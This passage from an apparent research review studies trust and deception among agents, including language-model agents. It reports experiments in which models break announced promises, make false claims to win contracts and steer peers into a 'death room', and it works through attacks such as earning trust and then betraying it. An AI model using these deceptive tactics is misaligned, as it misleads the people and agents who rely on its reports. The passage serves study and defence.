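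Evaluating every subset can take a lot of computation. An agent can instead evaluate a random sample of subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability.

### What the defence loses when everyone is honest

Small subsets are safer but contain less information. When Sun and colleagues increased k, agents earned more without attackers but became easier to mislead.

Information that only one sender has is the most likely to be lost. Even with a single liar, the condition for the median requires k to be less than half of n, so each message appears in fewer than half of the subsets. With 29 messages and k = 5, each appears in only 17% of them. If one honest sender has seen something the others missed, the subsets that include its message can't form a majority, just as those that include a lone liar's message can't.

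Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, observed this loss in three simulated tasks, including a version of the same food search with five agents. The subset defence gave some protection against attacks, but it performed poorly enough without them to lower its overall results. In another task, a treasure hunt, each agent knew where its own treasure was but needed others to collect it, so every message contained information that nobody else had. The groups were also small, and with only four messages reaching each agent, the condition allows only k = 1.

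### Learned filters and reliability weights

A receiver that can identify some liars can use more of the other messages. In the example with 29 messages, removing one of the three liars raises the largest k from 5 to 8.

An early learned filter, described in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), used one neural network to detect suspicious messages and another to reconstruct what the sender would have said honestly. In a simple traffic simulation, an attack reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In a harder version, the attack reduced the rate from 94.9% to 88.8%, and the filter raised it to 93.2%. The last two figures had margins of error of 7 to 8 percentage points, so the filter's benefit there is uncertain.

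The filter was vulnerable to attackers that adapted to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the team's reward in two versions of a hunting game fell by around 30% and 20%. They then trained a mixture of filters against a growing collection of attackers, which raised the expected reward by 2% to 11% compared with a single filter. They assumed that malicious agents do not communicate with each other, so the results offer little evidence about coordinated liars.

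Yu and colleagues' method reduces the influence of doubtful messages without removing them. The agent scores each possible action based on its own observations. Each message raises or lowers these scores, and its effect is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliable the message seems. The agent then converts the totals into probabilities of choosing each action. The scores add up much as in log-odds pooling, but each weight depends on both the message's content and what the agent has seen. For example, a message that places the target somewhere the agent has already searched should get a low weight.

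In training, a message counted as reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. This method performed best overall in Yu and colleagues' three tasks, against four kinds of attack not used in training. A hypothetical version that always classified messages correctly did better. The weights are least useful when a message contains information the receiver can't compare with anything it knows, so unique information is a problem for this method too, though for a different reason than in the subset defence.

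More recent work applies similar ideas to groups of language models. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences from 2025. G-Safeguard looks for anomalies in the network of messages between agents and isolates the agents that seem compromised. The other uses a language model's internal attention patterns to estimate how credible each message is. Abedini and colleagues object that such defences gain safety by cutting connections and ignore differences in how agents behave.

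### Stubborn agents in groups of language models

In a discussion, each agent both sends and receives messages. An honest agent that believes a lie will repeat it, so other agents may hear the lie from several apparently independent sources even if only one agent lied.

Abedini and colleagues describe such discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people influence each other's opinions. An agent's opinion is a set of probabilities for the possible answers. In each round, agent i updates its opinion bᵢ to

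γsᵢ + (1 − γ)[αbᵢ + (1 − α) Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ].

Here sᵢ is agent i's initial opinion, and γ is how strongly the agent holds on to that opinion. The resistance α is how much of its current opinion it keeps, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention it gives to agent j. If honest agents don't hold on to their initial opinions (γ = 0) and one agent never changes its mind, everyone eventually reaches full agreement on that agent's opinion.

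The language models discussed questions in ordinary language, without using this equation, and reported their probabilities after each round. Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation afterwards. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in opinions, depending on the model and the type of question. When fitted to the discussion up to round 7, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10.

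In the attacks, one agent received a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and instructions to defend it as its own view. Abedini and colleagues measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, on questions the group answered correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, this happened 33% of the time when all agents could talk to each other. In a star-shaped group, where all messages pass through a central agent, it happened 65% of the time if the attacker was at the centre and 24% if at the edge. Susceptibility varied considerably across the six language models.

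### Group size and the share of attackers

Attacks generally succeeded less often as groups grew from four to eight agents, although growth helped least when the attacker was at the centre of a star network. Each group had one attacker, so the attackers' share fell from 25% to 12.5%. The experiments therefore can't show whether larger groups are safer when the share of attackers stays the same.

The opinion model suggests that they are only slightly safer. Suppose everyone can talk to everyone and gives all others equal attention. In the long run, a share ψ of an honest agent's opinion comes from the others, and the remaining 1 − ψ comes from its own initial opinion. The table shows, for ψ = 0.8, how much of honest agents' final opinions comes from attackers that all defend the same answer.

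| Group size | One attacker | A quarter of the group are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 57% |
| 8 | 36% | 53% |
| 16 | 21% | 52% |

Adding honest agents dilutes the attacker's influence. But if attackers remain a quarter of the group, their influence never falls below 50%, however large the group is. In a very large group with the same ψ, attackers that make up a tenth of the agents still account for 29% of honest agents' opinions, because honest agents pass on what the attackers have persuaded them of.

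Dilution also requires attention to spread across the group. If one persuasive attacker always gets 30% of everyone's attention, it accounts for 55% of honest agents' opinions at any group size. Making honest agents more attached to their own views reduces the attacker's influence, but also makes it harder for them to learn from each other and agree.

### Trust weights

Abedini and colleagues prefer to defend by reducing the attention that unreliable agents get. A central operator tests each agent on questions with known answers and attaches a trust score to its messages. In one version, the score is the agent's accuracy on ten warm-up questions, squared to widen the gap between good and bad agents, so that 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. The operator then freezes the scores. In another version, the operator also updates them using a random 20% of later questions.

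The table shows how often attacks succeeded. In the last two columns, the attacker gives correct answers during the warm-up and starts lying afterwards.

| Language model | No trust scores | Frozen scores | Frozen scores, attacker earns trust first | Updated scores, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
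| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Frozen trust scores worked well against attackers that lied from the start, but were much worse than no scores against an attacker that earned trust first. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, because the attacker has to know which questions belong to the warm-up. They conclude that continuing to update the scores is an effective countermeasure. Updating reduced the damage for every model, but three of the five were still easier to mislead than they had been without trust scores.

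The receivers may also have used the scores badly. In a fully connected group of six, each honest agent hears four honest peers and the attacker. If the honest peers were right on 80% of the warm-up questions, their combined score would be 2.56, against 1 for an attacker with a perfect record. An agent that followed its instructions and added up the scores behind each answer would still side with its honest peers. The attacks' high success rates suggest that many agents deferred to the peer with the highest score instead.

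## Trust built from a track record

In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, some attackers answered correctly until their trust scores were high and then started lying. The same trick works on a single receiver that counts one sender's true and false reports. We can calculate how much the receiver loses using the payoffs from the deal example.

### Counting true and false reports

Let r be the probability that a sender's next report is true. A receiver that knows nothing about the sender can start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After t true reports and f false ones, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of each value proportional to

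rᵗ(1 − r)ᶠ.

This is a beta distribution, and its average is

(t + 1)/(t + f + 2).

The receiver's estimate is therefore the share of true reports in the record, after adding one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one. The distribution narrows as the record grows. Its standard deviation is 0.29 before any reports, 0.19 after two true reports and 0.09 after eight.

For a single deal, only the average matters. With G = 1 and L = 3, the receiver should take a recommended deal if its estimate is at least 0.75. The estimate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 after one true report and 0.75 after two. After two true reports, the receiver should therefore take the next recommended deal, provided it learns how the first two turned out even though it declined them.

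### Building trust in order to betray it

Suppose a sender makes eight true reports and then starts lying.

| Report | Estimate beforehand | Receiver's choice | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, true | 0.50, 0.67 | Declines | 0 |
| 3–8, true | 0.75 to 0.89 | Takes six good deals | +6 |
| 9, false | 0.90 | Takes a bad deal | +3 |
| 10, false | 0.82 | Takes a bad deal | 0 |
| 11, false | 0.75 | Takes a bad deal | −3 |
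| 12 | 0.69 | Declines | −3 |

The receiver believes three lies, so it gains 6, loses 9 and ends at −3. A longer run of true reports before the lies would not make this worse. Every three extra true reports let the sender tell one more lie that the receiver believes, but the receiver also gains 3 from those reports, so it always ends between −3 and −1.

The greater danger is that the sender can rebuild trust and then lie again. After the third lie, three more true reports bring the estimate back to exactly 0.75. The receiver declines those three good deals, accepts the next one and loses 3. If the sender keeps repeating this, the receiver loses 3 over every four deals and gains nothing. The receiver's estimate is accurate, since three-quarters of the reports are true. Its mistake is to assume that the lies come at random, because the sender lies only when the receiver will believe it.

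### When a liar should cash in

A true report is good evidence of honesty only if a liar would have been less likely to make it. Suppose a fifth of senders are liars that tell the truth until they are ready to betray the receiver, and the rest never lie. After eight true reports, the beta estimate of the sender's reliability is 0.9. But both kinds of sender produce this record, so the probability that the sender is a liar is still one in five. If it is a liar, whether its next report is true depends on what it gains by waiting.

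Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. Even an agent with hostile motives may be helpful for a long time, because credibility brings it further opportunities. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, and also describes when an agent benefits from exploiting its reputation.

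A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let a sender earn b from each good deal that the receiver takes and B from a believed lie, after which the receiver never deals with it again. If each deal is followed by another with probability d, permanent honesty is worth b/(1 − d), so lying now pays if

B > b/(1 − d).

If each honest deal earns the sender b = 0.5 and the chance of another deal is d = 0.9, staying honest is worth 5 in total, more than a lie that earns 3. The sender gains more by lying if a lie would earn more than 5, or if the chance of another deal falls below 0.83 when a lie would earn 3. A clean record is therefore least reassuring when the stakes suddenly rise or the relationship is about to end.

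### The deception bonus

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study how much a player can gain by shaping an opponent's expectations and then violating them. Their example is a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money.

They call play non-deceptive if the player announces a fixed mixture of actions and sticks to it. Randomising this way makes a player unpredictable but not deceptive, because the opponent knows the probabilities. The *deception bonus* is the total payoff from the best planned sequence of actions minus that from the best announced mixture.

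The opponents in this model are count-based learners, whose behaviour depends only on how often the player has chosen each action, not the order. One such learner uses empirical risk minimisation, a standard machine learning rule, which means it plays the action that would have earned it the most against all the player's past actions. The receiver that uses the beta distribution does the same, but adds the two imaginary reports to the record.

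In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, a player can exploit an opponent who counts its past moves but ignores their order. The player chooses one of two moves, and the opponent either guesses which or passes. A right guess wins the opponent 1 from the player, a wrong guess loses it 1 to the player, and passing earns it a tiny amount. The best mixture the player can announce is 50–50, which earns the player nothing. If the player instead alternates between the moves, the opponent passes whenever the counts are equal and otherwise guesses the move made more often. The player then makes the other move, so after the opening round it wins 1 in every second round for as long as the game lasts.

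The bonus is zero if one action is always best for the opponent, and it can be arbitrarily large if payoffs are unbounded. Ahmadi and colleagues measured it in games with random payoffs, running 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was consistently low in games where both players could gain and substantially larger in zero-sum games.

The deal example fits this pattern. Suppose the sender gains whatever the receiver loses. It can't earn more than 0 from any announced mixture, but three true reports followed by a lie earn it 0.75 per deal, so that is its long-run bonus. If the sender instead earns 1 from each believed lie and nothing else, it could announce that it will lie at random a quarter of the time, and a receiver that accepts at break-even would take every deal. The sender would earn 0.25 per deal, the same as from timing its lies, so the bonus would disappear. But a small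 deception bonus doesn't mean that deception does little harm, because the receiver breaks even against the announced mixture and loses 0.75 per deal when the sender times its lies.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best deceptive sequence against empirical risk minimisation is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. This means that no efficient method exists unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The same is true of coming within any constant factor of the best total, or within an error of T^α, where T is the number of rounds and α is any constant between 0 and 1. In one family of games, the deceiver may have to spend thousands of rounds preparing for a single profitable betrayal.

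The hardness result from Ahmadi and colleagues doesn't protect the receiver in the deal example. They also give an exact method that runs in manageable time when the player has few actions, and a sender that can only lie or tell the truth has two. The hardness result concerns the worst cases among large games, and it doesn't rule out a deceiver finding a sequence that is profitable but not optimal.

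### Remedies and their cost to honest senders

A receiver can give more weight to recent reports, for example by applying the same formula to only the last five. After five true reports its estimate is 0.86, and a single lie lowers this to 0.71. A sender with a long clean record can therefore lie only once before the receiver starts declining, instead of several times. The receiver keeps declining until the lie drops out of the five-report window. A liar that waits for this can cause a loss of 3 once every six deals, compared with once every four when the receiver counts all reports.

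Honest senders that sometimes make mistakes suffer more. The receiver trusts such a sender only when its last five reports were all correct, which happens 59% of the time if the sender is right 90% of the time. The receiver declines 41% of this sender's deals, although they are worth 0.6 each on average. If the receiver used the sender's full record, its estimate of the sender's accuracy would settle near 0.9, and it would eventually take almost every deal.

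Deception is also easier to plan against learners with a short memory. Ahmadi and colleagues give a method for deceiving learners that count only the last m actions. It mainly repeats one short sequence, and it earns at least half of the best possible payoff, provided that the deceiver's payoffs are never negative. For a fixed number of possible actions, its running time grows only polynomially with m.

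Another remedy is to scale trust to the stakes. The threshold of 0.75 depends on the ratio of L to G, not on the size of the deal, so a sender could make eight true reports about ordinary deals and then lie about one that is ten times larger. The receiver would lose 30 after gaining 6. It can instead start with an allowance of 1 and never risk more than that allowance plus its profits from this sender, much like the credit in Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule. It then can't lose more than 1 in total to any sender. If it can take part of a deal, it takes a third of the first one, risking 1 to gain 1/3. Its limit then grows by a third after each good deal, and the fifth deal is the first it can take in full.

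An honest sender that never errs sells the equivalent of only 2.2 of its first four deals. An honest sender that errs once in ten reports does much worse, because any error in those four deals uses up its whole allowance and the receiver never deals with it again. This happens to 34% of such senders.

Both remedies depend on the sender keeping its name. A liar that can return under a new name needs only two true reports to earn trust again, so it can cause a loss of 3 in every three deals. The receiver can discourage this by charging newcomers a fee. If a believed lie earns the sender 1, any fee above 1 makes it unprofitable to tell one lie per name. But a sender that first makes eight true reports can tell three lies and still profit after a fee of 2. A fee therefore works better if the receiver also has a short memory, because a long record then can't lead it to believe several lies in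 a row.

Honest newcomers have to pay the fee too. If they earn 0.5 per accepted deal, they need four accepted deals to earn back a fee of 2, in addition to the two that the receiver declines at the start. Senders with only a few deals to offer would stay away. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023), agents instead trust every teammate fully at first and adjust that trust based on whether its actions match its messages. Newcomers then lose nothing, but the agents always believe a liar's first message.

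Even an honest sender may lie to protect its reputation. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects the adviser of favouring one option. The adviser may avoid recommending that option, even when it is right, so as not to look biased. If the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information in equilibrium. A receiver that penalises senders for sounding like liars, rather than for being wrong, could create this problem for itself.

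### Why distrust can persist

The calculations with the uniform prior assumed that the receiver learns how every deal turned out, including those it declined. Receivers often don't learn this. For example, a buyer who turns down a used car rarely hears how it ran afterwards. A receiver that starts at 0.5 and learns only from the deals it takes would decline the first deal, learn nothing, and so decline every later deal too.

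A more trusting receiver can also get stuck. Suppose its estimate starts at exactly 0.75, as if it had already seen two true reports, and an honest sender is right 90% of the time. An error in any of the first three deals pushes the estimate below 0.75. The receiver then stops dealing, so it never sees the good deals that would have corrected its estimate. Over an unlimited series of deals, the receiver eventually stops dealing with exactly one-third of such senders, although each of their deals is worth 0.6 on average.

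This kind of feedback corrects excessive trust but not excessive distrust, and the receiver's caution looks justified because the last deal it saw was bad.

One-sided feedback does prevent the repeated betrayals described above, because a liar can't win back trust with true reports about deals that the receiver declines. This receiver stops trusting a sender as soon as it has lost more than it has gained from that sender, and it never loses more than 3 to any one of them. To give honest senders another chance, it has to take an occasional deal that looks bad, or give up some payoff to observe the sender's past acts, as the samplers of McNamara and colleagues do.

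### Learning from other agents' opinions

A receiver could also ask others about a sender it no longer deals with, but they may lie too. Agents in the simulations of Enßlin and colleagues face this problem whenever they discuss each other's honesty. Each agent stores its opinion of another as a beta distribution, with the same uniform prior as above.

If a message was honest, the listener should credit the speaker with a true statement and use the content. If it was a lie, the listener should record the lie and ignore the content. The listener is usually unsure which it was, so it weights the two updates by how credible the message seems. It then summarizes the result with one beta distribution per agent, chosen to lose as little information as possible. This discards some useful knowledge, for example that exactly one of two agents who accuse each other must be lying.

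Receivers differ in how they judge credibility.

| Receiver | How it judges a message |
|---|---|
| Naive | Believes everything |
| Deaf | Ignores the content; uses the speaker's reputation and "blushing", which gives away a tenth of most agents' lies |
| Uncritical | Uses the content, reputation and blushing, and believes speakers who say unexpectedly bad things about themselves |
| Critical | Also distrusts messages that differ surprisingly from its own opinion |
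| Smart | Also asks whether a message fits the speaker's real opinion or looks like a lie tailored to the listener |

Enßlin and colleagues ran 300 rounds of conversation between three agents that told the truth 27%, 80% and 97% of the time. Deaf agents learned slowly about each other but got the tendencies right. Uncritical agents reached much more accurate opinions by exchanging information. However, they became too sure of an estimate that understated the 80% agent's honesty, and that agent came to believe it too. Critical agents ended up with similar opinions but took longer to accept bad news about the liar. When the liar was smart, understanding the others mainly helped it tell more convincing lies.

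The differences were clearer when one agent did nothing but claim to be extremely honest. A naive agent would accept this the first time. Uncritical agents quickly came to hold a high opinion of the speaker. Critical agents that started out sceptical grew more sceptical at first. But they judged surprise against the median of their last ten messages, so after five rounds of propaganda, extreme claims no longer seemed unusual and they began to believe them. The agent that had been most sceptical changed its mind the most, although all of them eventually lost faith in the speaker again. In another run, a smart agent wavered, then recognised the propaganda and persuaded two critical agents to distrust it.

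These comparisons between receivers come from single runs of a chaotic system, and Enßlin and colleagues call such differences only indicative. But they also ran 100 simulations for each of several types of liar, with critical listeners. An ordinary liar had an average reputation of 0.2, while a liar that never told the truth averaged 0.4, because it never gave itself away by making an honest confession. The agent that was honest 97% of the time averaged only about 0.65 in the runs with an ordinary liar, because it contradicted the others so often that it sometimes seemed to be the liar.

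### Teaching language models to use a track record

Language models that consult each other can look at how their peers have answered before. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that small models made little use of this information. They trained models with about 3 billion parameters to answer mathematics and programming questions after seeing five earlier rounds and the current answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong. In a "Flip" test, the two peers swapped roles. With the peers' reasoning visible, one model's accuracy on mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, so this one had mostly been judging the current answers. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

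Epistemic Context Learning makes the model use the record by splitting the task in two:

1. The model sees only the earlier questions and the peers' answers to them, and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is.
2. It then sees this summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer the record itself, and gives its own answer.

The record doesn't include the correct answers, so the model must work out who was right. In one version of the method, it must also name the most reliable peer, and training rewards it for doing so correctly. This raised accuracy on the mathematics questions from 73.0% to 81.1% when the model saw only the peers' answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when it also saw their reasoning. Adding the same reward without splitting the task reduced accuracy, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

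Zhou and colleagues then tested larger models with four peers, of which one was always right and three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. They trained the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and gave the others only the two-step instructions. On a general knowledge test, most models named the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On a harder science test, the two small models named it only 40–53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, as one would expect if they couldn't tell which earlier answers were correct.

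The method usually improved accuracy in this setting, sometimes by a large margin. But the test sets were small, with 90 questions in one and 40 in the science test, where a single question changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. Results were less consistent when the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the Flip test to see whether models now relied on the record. The table shows the models' accuracy on the general knowledge test in the version with a free summary, when they saw only their peers' answers. The last column gives the share of questions on which the trusted peer can flip before using the record lowers accuracy overall. This calculation assumes that a flip doesn't affect a model that never sees the record.

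| Model | No record | Record, peers consistent | Record, peers flipped | Break-even share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% | 67% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 25% |

Zhou and colleagues take the drops as proof that the method works, since a model that ignored its own summary would not be misled by it. They also acknowledge the risk of relying too much on peers that later fail or become compromised. For Gemini 3 Flash, the record adds 12 percentage points when the trusted peer stays reliable and subtracts 38 when it becomes unreliable, about the same one-to-three ratio as in the deal example. GPT-5-mini lost little in the Flip test, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answers against its own knowledge,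 but it also gained little from the record.

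## How language-model agents treat each other's claims

In the experiments on stubborn agents and track records, researchers decided in advance which peers would be wrong. Language models also mislead each other without being told to. Several 2026 experiments measured how often they do so, and others tested how well models judge what they hear. Most use small games with known payoffs, so researchers can compare the models' choices with the best available ones.

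### Broken promises in one-shot games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six well-known games. In one, the diner's dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, and each diner orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In each test, the prompt listed the public announcements of the model and the other players, and the model then chose its real action in private. Shi and colleagues tested every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players, and used the most common of five answers for each.

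On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made little difference. The average is lower than the two-thirds expected from an agent that ignored its announcement and chose at random, if every game counts equally. Such an agent would break its promise half the time in the three games with two actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six. The models hadn't written the announcements, so these broken promises weren't lies in Sobel's sense.

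The models broke promises 73% of the time when doing so would help the individual model without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when it would help the model at the group's expense. This suggests some reluctance to harm others, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games, so other features of the games may explain part of the difference.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning the models gave for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, more than half of these explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues infer that the models were maximising payoffs without reflecting on their promises. That may be right, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could easily have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it.

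### Promises that the models make themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements in the same six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, made announcements in turn, and then chose their actions privately. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted each of the others. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran the same model. Each figure is based on 1,000 decisions by 20 groups.

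| Game | Main difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Everyone shares the cost of an expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must volunteer, or all the others lose | 29% | 62% | 66% |
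| Public goods | Players gain by not contributing to a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | The reward depends on the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

None of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. All of them were fairly honest in the weakest-link game, where players do best by choosing the same high effort, so they have little reason to mislead each other. But conflicting interests don't fully explain the dishonesty, since the Llama agents were most honest in the fishing game, where a player can gain by promising restraint and then catching more.

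The rate of broken promises is also a poor measure of the harm done. In the diner's dilemma, the GPT agents announced cheap dishes but ordered expensive ones, and each earned 2.00 per round. The Llama agents broke their promises just as often, but they announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones. They each earned 2.99, almost the 3.00 earned under full cooperation.

In the El Farol game, the Llama agents earned about 0 per round, the payoff for staying at home. Since they broke nearly all their announcements, they must have said that they would go out and then stayed in. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.4 or 8.6 per round out of a possible 10, depending on whether it announced first or last. It must have gone to the bar in most rounds even though the others had said they were going too. When nearly all senders say the opposite of the truth, as here, a receiver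 does best by inverting their messages. A single GPT agent among four Llama agents earned only 1.3 or 3.3. *When Agents Lie* describes payoff gaps in this game as minimal, but its detailed results show these large ones.

Agents sometimes became more honest with experience, which made them predictable but not always more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, all the Claude agents' announcements were false in the first round, but only 6% were false in the second. They kept ordering expensive dishes but began to say so. In the public goods game, false announcements by GPT agents fell from 97% to 5%, but their payoffs imply that they contributed almost nothing in the last round. False announcements by Claude agents fell from 100% to 8%, and their average contribution rose from nothing to about two of their five tokens.

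When agents broke a promise, they were usually doing what they had privately planned. In the diner's dilemma, for example, this was true of more than 95% of the false announcements by GPT and Llama agents. The exception was GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where it was true of only 4.5%, so these agents mostly changed their minds after hearing the others. The agents wrote the plans because they were prompted to, and the plans may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

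### Who exploits whom in mixed groups

Shi and colleagues also mixed two models in the same group, and some of the clearest exploitation occurred in the diner's dilemma. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers everyone else's by 1.2, so a selfish diner always orders it. The table shows average payoffs per round in groups of Claude and Llama agents. Where there are two figures, the lone agent announced first in one version and last in the other. The last column is calculated from the payoffs.

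| Claude agents in a group of five | Payoff of each Llama agent | Payoff of each Claude agent | Rounds in which Llama agents ordered cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | – | 99% |
| 1 | 1.95 or 1.98 | 5.99 or 5.54 | 92% or 83% |
| 2 | 1.24 | 4.33 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 3.34 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.02 or −0.10 | 2.62 or 2.67 | 52% or 56% |
| 5 | – | 2.00 | – |

Each additional Claude agent lowered the Llama agents' payoff by between 0.6 and 1.0. Each drop would have been 1.2 if the Llama agents had always ordered the cheap dish, so they protected themselves to some extent, but never fully. A Llama agent among four Claude agents could have earned 2.00 by always ordering the expensive dish. The Llama agents behaved much like a receiver that takes fewer deals as liars become more common but doesn't stop taking them when the share of liars reaches the break-even point.

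Shi and colleagues attribute the exploitation to Llama treating announcements as commitments and adjusting to them, while Claude and GPT treat them as cheap talk. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. When a lone Llama agent announced first among four Claude agents, the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time but made false announcements in only 14% of rounds. The Llama agent was mostly told what they would do, and it still ordered the cheap dish about half the time. Among four GPT agents, which made false announcements in 79% of rounds, it ordered the cheap dish in only 31% of rounds and earned 0.82. It did worse with the more honest partners. Trust in false announcements can't explain much of its losses with Claude, but a tendency to cooperate whatever the others do would.

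The results for GPT and Llama are harder to interpret. A lone Llama agent earned less than the four GPT agents around it, but when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents 1.53. These payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered cheap in about 90% of rounds, compared with at most 10% when there was only one Llama agent. Neither explanation predicts this reversal. Each condition had only 20 groups, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it, but it is a reason not to predict how a mixed group will behave from tests of each model alone.

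### Bidders that learn to win

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied bidders that can lie without being caught. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents compete for a contract, and each knows its own true abilities, costs and timetable. A client chooses between them based only on what they say. An auditor that sees the private facts counts the false claims. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, plays both the client and the auditor. After a session, the bidder reviews what happened, rewrites its own instructions and bids again.

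The table shows averages for six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, when their instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing a false claim | 48% | 63% |

The bidders made only a tenth more false claims than at the start, but won more than six times as many contracts. They must therefore have improved in some way other than lying more often, such as by choosing claims that the client found persuasive.

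Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It allows only one revision, and no population of honest and dishonest bidders competes over time. The client doesn't check claims or learn from bad choices. It has to choose one of the bidders, so unlike receivers in the checking model, it can't refuse to deal with liars.

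The comparison with honest bidders has a more serious problem, because those bidders also made false claims. In another version, Ying and colleagues told the models to revise their strategies towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, but both Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, more than without this guidance. Ying and colleagues read this as a sign that honest bidders need more intense rhetoric, but the measure counts false claims. Models guided towards deception did carry their success over to new scenarios more reliably. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract when guided towards deception and 67% when guided towards honesty, a difference of about three contracts between two kinds of dishonest bidder.

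These bidders usually recognised their own deception. When they had revised their strategies without guidance, their self-assessments identified every case that the auditor found. After guidance towards deception, Gemini missed a third of the cases and Qwen 30%, often because they described false claims as legitimate tactics.

### An informed agent among uninformed ones

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the problem in one game. Four agents must each choose one of four rooms, three of which contain food and one of which is a death room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents that share one score 1 each, and three or more score 0. An agent in the death room scores −1. One agent learns from a private message which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents have 35 seconds to exchange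 messages, then another 35 seconds in which they can also commit to a room.

The informed agent has only a small reason to mislead anyone. If all four agents avoid the death room and spread out as well as they can, two of them score 2 and two score 1, for an average of 1.5. If one agent enters the death room, the other three can each score 2. So the informed agent gains 0.5 on average by sending another agent there, while the victim loses 2.5.

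Casey and colleagues ran the game 392 times, with four different models in each run. Each of eight models was the informed agent in 49 runs. A panel of three other models labelled the messages, and fixed rules then sorted each run by what the informed agent had said and done. The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of runs. When they were the informed agent, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run, GPT-5.6 Sol in 90% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were not more honest.

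Deception here includes silence. Grok withheld what it knew in 69% of runs, either by saying nothing or by agreeing to a plan that put someone else in the death room. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% and 82% of runs. Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's main behaviour as a false statement about a room or about its own knowledge in only one of the 392 runs. A receiver that looked only for false statements would have missed nearly all the deception.

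Deception also helped the informed agent very little. It got a food room to itself in 91% of all runs, and this share was similar whether it behaved honestly or deceptively.

### Honest warnings that failed

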